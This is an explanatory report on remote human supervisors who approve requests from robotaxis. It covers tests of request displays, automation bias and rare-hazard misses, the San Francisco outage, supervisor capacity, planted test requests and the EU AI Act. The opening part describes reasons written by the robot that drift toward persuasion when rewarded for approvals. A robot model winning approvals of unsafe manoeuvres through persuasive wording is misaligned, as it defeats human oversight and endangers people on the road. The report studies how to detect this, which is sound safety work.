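| Wording | Good approvals | Bad approvals | Reward for approvals | Reward with harm included |
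|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe gap available" | 76 | 8 | 84 | 76 − 40 = 36 |
| "Area in front of van hidden" | 72 | 2 | 74 | 72 − 10 = 62 |

Calculating this reward requires knowing which approvals were good, which the operating log doesn't reliably show. If a child is behind the van once in 1,000 passes, 999 careless approvals will end without an accident and look correct. Refused requests have no outcome to learn from. Reviewers therefore have to judge a sample of requests from the full recordings, without seeing the reason the model wrote.

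A company's messages can drift towards persuasion even if it doesn't train a model. If managers compare two message templates and keep the one with fewer refusals or faster answers, they are selecting for approval, just as training can. After any change to the wording, the company should check whether supervisors approve more of the unsafe requests in its test set.

### A test for a new display

The test needs three displays. The first shows the pictures, the planned path and the question without a reason. The second adds the reason the company wants to test. The third replaces that reason with a sentence of similar length that contains no useful information, such as "The vehicle requires assistance in order to continue its route." If this filler raises approvals as much as the real reason does, supervisors are responding to the presence of text rather than its content.

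Testers should randomly assign supervisors to displays during the same period and report how many people drop out of each group. These steps would have removed two of the doubts about the scouting-robot experiment. The participants should be trained supervisors or people with the same qualifications.

Most requests in the test should be safe, as in normal work. If half are unsafe, participants will soon expect trouble and refuse more often than they would on a real shift. Testers plant several kinds of fault among the ordinary requests.

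| Planted fault | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Van is parked and the oncoming lane is clear | Approve |
| Danger that the robot reports correctly | Van may be queuing, and its brake lights are on | Refuse |
| Wrong perception | A cyclist is on the video but has no outline | Refuse |
| Wrong reason, safe action | Request blames cones, but a harmless plastic sheet caused it | Approve |
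| Wrong reason, unsafe action | Request blames cones, but a fallen cable behind them caused it | Refuse |

The right answer depends on whether the manoeuvre is safe, so refusing a safe one because the robot's reason is wrong counts as a false refusal. The mistake is understandable, and the company should want to hear about it. Testers also have to confirm that each danger is visible on the display. If the danger is a cyclist and no picture shows them, testers should attribute an approval to a gap in what the robot sends and report it separately from supervisors' mistakes.

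Supervisors in the test need an "I can't tell" button, because a real display should have one. Testers can count it as a refusal if the car stays where it is, but they should also report how often supervisors press it, because a display that leaves them unable to judge half of all safe requests would be of little use.

Each participant should answer some requests without a time limit and others at the pace of a busy shift, with the next request already waiting, because an explanation long enough to help in the first condition may do harm in the second. Schrank and colleagues' digit task is another way to add pressure. Their participants took about seven seconds longer to clear a request when the task was harder.

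Participants' pay should reflect the company's chosen harm ratio. With a ratio of 50, a good approval could earn one point and a bad one could lose 50. Participants should not learn after each answer whether they were right, because supervisors rarely do. A session of an hour or two can't show how people behave after months of work. The section "Preventing routine approval when requests are many" covers that behaviour.

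### How many requests the test needs

The number of unsafe requests limits the test, because only they can produce false approvals. For two displays with false-approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of unsafe requests that supervisors must answer on each display is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

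| False-approval rates to tell apart | Unsafe requests per display | All requests per display, if 5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 29 | 580 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 3,920 |
| 10% and 15% | 682 | 13,640 |

These figures assume that all answers are independent, but a careless supervisor tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose each supervisor answers 200 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1. The required number of unsafe requests then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Telling 10% from 20% therefore takes about 372 unsafe requests per display, or 38 supervisors for each display and 114 for all three.

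A small company may not have that many supervisors. It could have each one use all three displays, in varying order and with different scenes, so that each person is their own comparison. It could also raise the share of unsafe requests to 10%, which halves the number of requests needed but may make participants more alert than they would be at work. A test with ten supervisors can still reveal a display as bad as B, but it could easily miss a doubling of false approvals from 10% to 20%. A result of "no significant difference" from such a test would not prove that the company's new reasons are safe.

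## Preventing routine approval when requests are many

A supervisor who refuses nine out of ten unsafe requests in a two-hour test may refuse far fewer after six months in the job. By then they will have answered tens of thousands of requests, nearly all harmless. The company's records would still show a human approval for every manoeuvre, even if the supervisor had stopped checking.

### How approval becomes a habit

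Supervisors start to approve requests routinely because unsafe ones are rare. A supervisor who answers 600 requests in a seven-hour shift would see an unsafe one about every other shift if one request in 1,000 were unsafe, and about every 17 shifts if one in 10,000 were.

People often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

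Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In a separate session where half the cases had cancer, radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers.

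Vague reasons make routine approval more likely. If every request reads "Obstacle ahead. Proceed?", the supervisor can't tell from the text which requests are unsafe, and so has little reason to read it. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) reports a similar problem among doctors and nurses, who were less likely to act on software reminders when they received more of them per patient and when more of them were repeats. The clinicians were ignoring advice, whereas a robot's supervisor would be granting permission, but both responses let work continue.

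Time pressure can also encourage routine approval. In their letters to the senator, Waymo wrote that it measures "correctness and handling time", and Motional that it measures how long supervisors take to connect and resolve a request. Software can time every answer, but someone has to review an answer to establish whether it was correct. A supervisor who cuts their average time from 20 seconds to 12 improves their speed score immediately, but any extra false approvals may never affect their correctness score. There is no public evidence that these measures have made supervisors careless.

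By this stage the supervisor may be approving requests out of habit. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of research on such habits, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, and that they make errors by following imperfect advice. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not fix the careless checking, and training or instructions did not prevent the errors from following imperfect advice.

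Experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced graded 80% and 20% correctly, respectively.

Eventually the supervisor approves an unsafe request. Usually no child steps out and no car comes the other way, so the supervisor has one more reason to approve the next request.

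Nobody has publicly shown this whole sequence in robot supervisors. The companies don't publish what share of their requests are harmless, and the evidence on rarity, repetition and habit comes from other kinds of work. A supervisor's task may be easier than searching a picture for a tool, because the request usually points to the problem. The wrong answer about the Austin school bus fits the pattern, but a poor picture or the wording of the question could explain it just as well.

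If the search results did carry over, the effect would be large. A fleet that sends 6,000 requests an hour, of which one in 10,000 is unsafe, sends about 14 unsafe requests a day. Supervisors would wrongly approve about one of these a day if they missed 7%, and about four if they missed 30%.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a supervisor to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate, and wait for the answer.

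The times below come from the filing and from text messages between the city's mayor and Waymo's chief executive, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reported.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected, with no notable problems for the cars |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
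| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor writes that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking or recalling cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive writes that all the reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops. The commission defined a stop as two minutes or more in which the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff retrieved the remaining vehicles manually. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

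Waymo wrote that, besides stops to wait for an answer, the total of 1,593 may include stops for congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary traffic, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It added that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The filing doesn't give the number of requests the cars sent, the time they waited for answers or the number of stops due to that wait.

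Lost connections may have been a problem as well as slow answers. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with Waymo. The filing gives the volume of requests as the cause and does not mention lost connections. Extra supervisors can shorten a queue, but they cannot help a car that has no connection.

The cars that waited were following the cautious rule that silence never counts as permission, and the outage shows the harm this rule can do when answers are slow. No public evidence shows that supervisors approved requests carelessly that evening, but the conditions made it easy to do so. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many supervisors probably saw the same question repeatedly,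 and the right answer was probably almost always yes.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company told reporters that its confirmation process dated from early deployment, when it was a sensible precaution for a few cars, and that it became a bottleneck as the fleet grew.

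### How many requests 70 people can answer

Waymo has about 70 supervisors on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. The company does not publish its request rate or average handling time, so the other figures here are assumptions.

If each request takes 20 seconds, one person can answer 180 an hour and 70 people can answer 12,600.

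| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests from 3,000 vehicles per hour | Share of capacity | Growth of the queue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 48% | None |
| 4 | 12,000 | 95% | None on average, but any surge causes delays |
| 6 | 18,000 | 143% | 5,400 |

At six requests per vehicle, a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour joins a queue of 5,400 and waits about 26 minutes. To keep up, the company would need 100 supervisors, or its current 70 would need to answer each request in 14 seconds instead of 20. The company cannot hire and train 30 people during a power cut, so the supervisors will be under pressure to answer six seconds faster, and they may do so by not checking the oncoming lane.

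An outage in a single city could overload the whole team. If each of the 829 vehicles in San Francisco sent about 15 requests an hour, or one every four minutes, they would use all 12,600 of the team's hourly answers, even with no requests from anywhere else.

Actual capacity could be higher or lower than this. Waymo sends each request only to someone certified for that type, so not all 70 people can answer every request. Handling times also vary. Participants in the seven-screen study took about 30 seconds to clear a vehicle past a puddle, and at that speed 70 people could answer only 8,400 requests an hour.

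However, Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a supervisor answers. If 60% of the 18,000 requests were resolved this way, the remaining 7,200 would be manageable. But this reduction is least dependable in an emergency, because a dark traffic light stays dark while the car waits, unlike a parked van, which may drive off.

Requests that resolve themselves could also make supervisors less careful. If the car has often moved on by the time they answer, they may conclude that their answers rarely matter. A display could prevent this by withdrawing resolved requests immediately and marking those where the car is still waiting.

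### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to stop asking questions that always get the same answer. For dead traffic lights, people can mark a region as blacked out, which settles the question once for many cars. This saves a lot of work, but an incorrect mark affects every car in the region.

A single answer to a group of requests should cover only what the cases have in common. For example, the lights may be out across a whole district while a police officer directs traffic at one of its junctions. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car in a region marked as having an outage still has to check each junction for an officer, and ask if it is unsure.

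Removing harmless requests also makes the unsafe ones less rare. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and the company eliminates 90% of the harmless ones, the unsafe share rises to about one in 100. At that rate, people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment still missed 30% of the tools they were looking for. Supervisors who receive fewer requests have more time for each one, but they may not use it.

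A company can also reduce requests in the wrong way, by having its robots carry on when they should ask. The other reason for the November recall was that cars had entered closed freeway lanes. The recall reports do not mention whether those cars consulted a supervisor, but a car that fails to recognise a closure has no reason to. A falling request rate is therefore an improvement only if rule violations and other errors don't rise too.

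### "I can't tell" and second reviewers

An "I can't tell" button helps only if pressing it is as easy as approving. If the company counts each press as an unresolved request or a slow answer, supervisors will learn to avoid the button. The company should leave these answers out of individual speed scores and use them to find displays and request types that need improvement.

After an answer of "I can't tell", the robot usually has to stay where it is, which is sometimes dangerous. Axios reported that a Waymo car trying to make a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026. A police officer got in and drove the car away, and by Waymo's account the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. An answer of "I can't tell" should therefore send the request to someone who can act, with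 a deadline that depends on where the robot is.

The company can require two approvals for serious cases, such as passing a school bus or entering a closed road. If 2% of 6,000 requests an hour need a second reviewer, that adds only 120 reviews. Reviewing every request twice would bring the total to 12,000, which is 95% of the team's capacity, and would increase the time pressure that encourages careless approval.

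The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's answer. If each reviewer approves 30% of unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 9%. In practice the figure will be higher, because both see the same pictures. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer helps most when they have extra information, such as another camera view or a recording from a car that passed the same place earlier.

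### Planted requests

Airport security services project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. A robot company can test supervisors in a similar way by adding recorded or edited requests, for which the correct answers are known, to their normal work. The software must never send a supervisor's response to a test request to a real vehicle, and supervisors should know that the company uses such tests.

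If 1% of requests are planted as tests, a supervisor who answers 600 requests a shift gets six tests per shift, or 120 over 20 shifts. If all the planted requests are unsafe, 120 are enough to estimate a false-approval rate of about 10% to within roughly five percentage points. The tests take up 1% of the team's time. A few harmless planted requests would also be useful, because otherwise supervisors who learn to recognise the tests could refuse them all.

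Planted requests can improve performance as well as measure it, but a few scattered through a shift may not be enough to improve it. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people miss rare targets because they need stronger evidence before reporting one, not because they have lost the ability to recognise them. This is a change in the cut-off described in "Testing whether supervisors make better decisions". Several attempts to correct it failed, but short retraining sessions worked when targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. The benefit lasted into periods when targets were rare again.

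A supervisor could therefore start each shift by judging recorded requests for a few minutes, half of them unsafe, and getting immediate feedback. This has not been tested on people who supervise robots. It is easy to try, and the company could use the planted requests later in the shift to measure whether it helps.

Neither method works if supervisors can spot the tests. They may notice that a cyclist edited into the footage has no shadow, or that a request comes from a street where the company has no cars. Recordings of real near misses work better, but a company needs a steady supply because supervisors tell their colleagues about the ones they have seen.

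### Replaying a sample of real requests

Planted requests measure how supervisors handle dangers the company has thought of. Reviewers have to replay real requests as the supervisor saw them to find dangers the company missed. They should not know what the supervisor answered or how the manoeuvre ended, since an approval looks better to someone who knows that nothing went wrong.

A purely random sample finds few mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and supervisors approve 30% of those, there are three false approvals in 10,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. Reviewers should therefore take extra samples where mistakes are likelier or more harmful:

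- answers given in under five seconds
- requests near schools, railways or emergency vehicles
- requests that arrived during a surge
- cases where the robot's later sensor data contradicted the answer

They still need a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate and to discover dangerous kinds of request missing from the list.

### Limiting the fleet

If supervisors cannot answer more requests without rushing, the company has to run fewer robots. The largest fleet that a team can support is

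vehicles = supervisors × answers per hour × share of time spent answering ÷ requests per vehicle per hour

Suppose the company wants supervisors to spend no more than 70% of their time answering requests, so that they can handle a surge and take breaks. If 70 supervisors can each answer 180 requests an hour and each vehicle makes two requests an hour, the limit is 4,410 vehicles, slightly below the 4,488 that Waymo recalled in November. If each vehicle makes six requests an hour, the limit falls to 1,470.

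InsideEVs has reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Under the same assumptions, Waymo would need about 318 supervisors on duty or would need to cut requests to about one per vehicle every two and a quarter hours. Waymo told the senator that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile and that it expects this to continue. It could therefore manage with far fewer than 318 supervisors on a normal day but still have too few during an emergency.

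Reducing the fleet works better before a surge than during one. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb, but the cars still had to cross dark junctions to return to the depot. Zoox told the senator that it monitors its supervisors' workload in real time and, when necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more supervisors or transfer requests to another centre. For these measures to work in an emergency, the company has to start them while its supervisors are still well below full capacity.

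Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters after the outage that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, mobile networks and a remote operations centre at the same time, so the proof would have to cover cars whose requests get no answer.

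### What the companies check

The letters to the senator describe how the companies check their supervisors, in varying detail.

| Company | How it checks supervisors | What follows a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Performance metrics, review of recorded sessions | An investigation that can lead to changes in tools or processes |
| May Mobility | Database of interactions, live observation by managers | Simulation of the event and counselling, then dismissal if the problem persists |
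| Motional | Completed interactions and time taken | Not described |
| Nuro | Continuous monitoring and auditing | Not described |
| Tesla | Weekly audits of selected sessions, random audits of help requests | Removal from duty for coaching |
| Waymo | Correctness, handling time and a sample of events | Instant decertification and remedial training |
| Zoox | Regular tests and audits, live supervision | Immediate support and feedback where appropriate |

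Waymo gives the most detail about training. Its supervisors must pass a certification test for each type of request before they answer live ones, and retrain every six months. Team leads hold monthly coaching sessions based on sampled events. These are sensible measures against a lack of knowledge, but a supervisor who knows what an active school bus looks like can still miss one after 500 harmless requests.

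Waymo also cites an audit by TÜV SÜD, whose auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, watched training and daily work, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the AVSC best practice. This is stronger evidence than a company's own description, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate for supervisors and no test of how the team copes with a surge. Waymo reported the audit in November 2025, a month before the outage.

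Supervisors' shifts and breaks differ widely between companies. Aurora's supervisors work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work for 6 hours and 55 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets supervisors log out whenever they are tired, and its software immediately stops sending them requests. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people get worse at detecting rare signals within about half an hour. This supports frequent breaks, though those studies involved continuous watching rather than a series of short tasks.

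None of the letters gives a false-approval rate or mentions planted requests. A company may use planted requests without having told the senator, but the public can't tell from a list of procedures whether supervisors still check what they approve.

### Who is responsible for a bad approval

When a supervisor approves an unsafe manoeuvre that ends in an accident, people can easily conclude that the supervisor caused it, because the log shows their name, the time and a click. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

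One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed. They received much of the early blame, although the display had given them good reason to make that mistake.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber for lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. The driver had to watch the road continuously, whereas a supervisor answers requests, but both must notice a rare failure in a system that nearly always works.

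Remote assistance creates a similar tension, because companies assure the public that their vehicles drive safely without the supervisor, yet Waymo decertifies supervisors instantly for mistakes. The penalty is hard to explain unless the supervisor's answers affect safety, and if they do, the company shares responsibility for giving supervisors a clear question, an adequate picture and enough time.

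To find out whether a mistaken approval was due to a careless supervisor or a bad display, the company can show the same recorded request to ten other trained supervisors, mixed in with ordinary requests and at the same pace. If seven of them also approve it, punishing the first supervisor will not prevent the next accident. If all ten refuse, the first supervisor probably missed something the display made clear, though fatigue or a long run of harmless requests may still explain why.

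Punishment also affects what supervisors report, because someone who expects to lose their certification has a reason to keep quiet about mistakes nobody else noticed. Those are the mistakes the company most needs to hear about. Aurora says it does not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. Removing a supervisor from duty for retraining can still be right, as long as the company also fixes the display.

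### The refusal to publish request rates

None of the seven companies would tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles use remote assistance, so outsiders can't tell whether supervisors have 20 seconds per request or two minutes. Waymo's public numbers are consistent with any rate from almost nothing to one answered request every two miles. Its cars drive more than four million miles a week, and 70 people who took 20 seconds per answer could handle about 2.1 million requests in that time.

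Waymo argues that request rates are trade secrets and that the raw number is not material to how well its system performs, since the car often resolves the question itself. May Mobility wrote that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. They have a point, because a reckless robot that never asks would have the best score. But these are reasons to publish better figures. A useful set would include:

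- requests that a person answered, per 1,000 miles
- the typical wait and the longest 1% of waits
- the share of time that supervisors spent answering in the busiest hour
- the shares of requests approved, refused and answered "I can't tell"
- the false-approval rate on planted requests

Waymo already tracks request rates by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing, so at least some of this would take little extra work. If a company can show that publication would harm it, a regulator could still receive the figures in confidence and publish industry totals.

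The outage shows that disclosure is possible. Waymo first claimed confidentiality for the number of stops, then chose to release it, while reserving the right to keep such data secret elsewhere. Its regular reports to the state are less open. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) wrote that Waymo redacts how long its cars' stoppages last and where they stop away from the kerb.

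### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses routine approval more directly than American law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

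Awareness may not achieve much, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The general duty of effective oversight is more promising, because a company would struggle to call its oversight effective if supervisors approved most of the unsafe requests in a test. For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 also normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for robots.

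The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Section A of the AI Act's first annex. The postponed duties include human oversight, according to a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

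Article 14 does not directly apply to most of the robots discussed here. Road vehicles and drones come under laws in Section B of the same annex, and only a few articles of the amended act apply to those products, Article 14 not among them. Machinery, which covers many warehouse robots, used to be in Section A, but the omnibus moved it to Section B, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 14 is more likely to apply to a surgical robot than to a driverless car, since the original act listed medical devices in Section A.

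The requirements may still apply to robots indirectly. For vehicles and drones, the AI Act requires the European Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the existing safety laws. For machinery, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission must add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, so that they apply from 2 August 2028. The wording of those acts will determine how much a warehouse operator must do to prevent routine approval.
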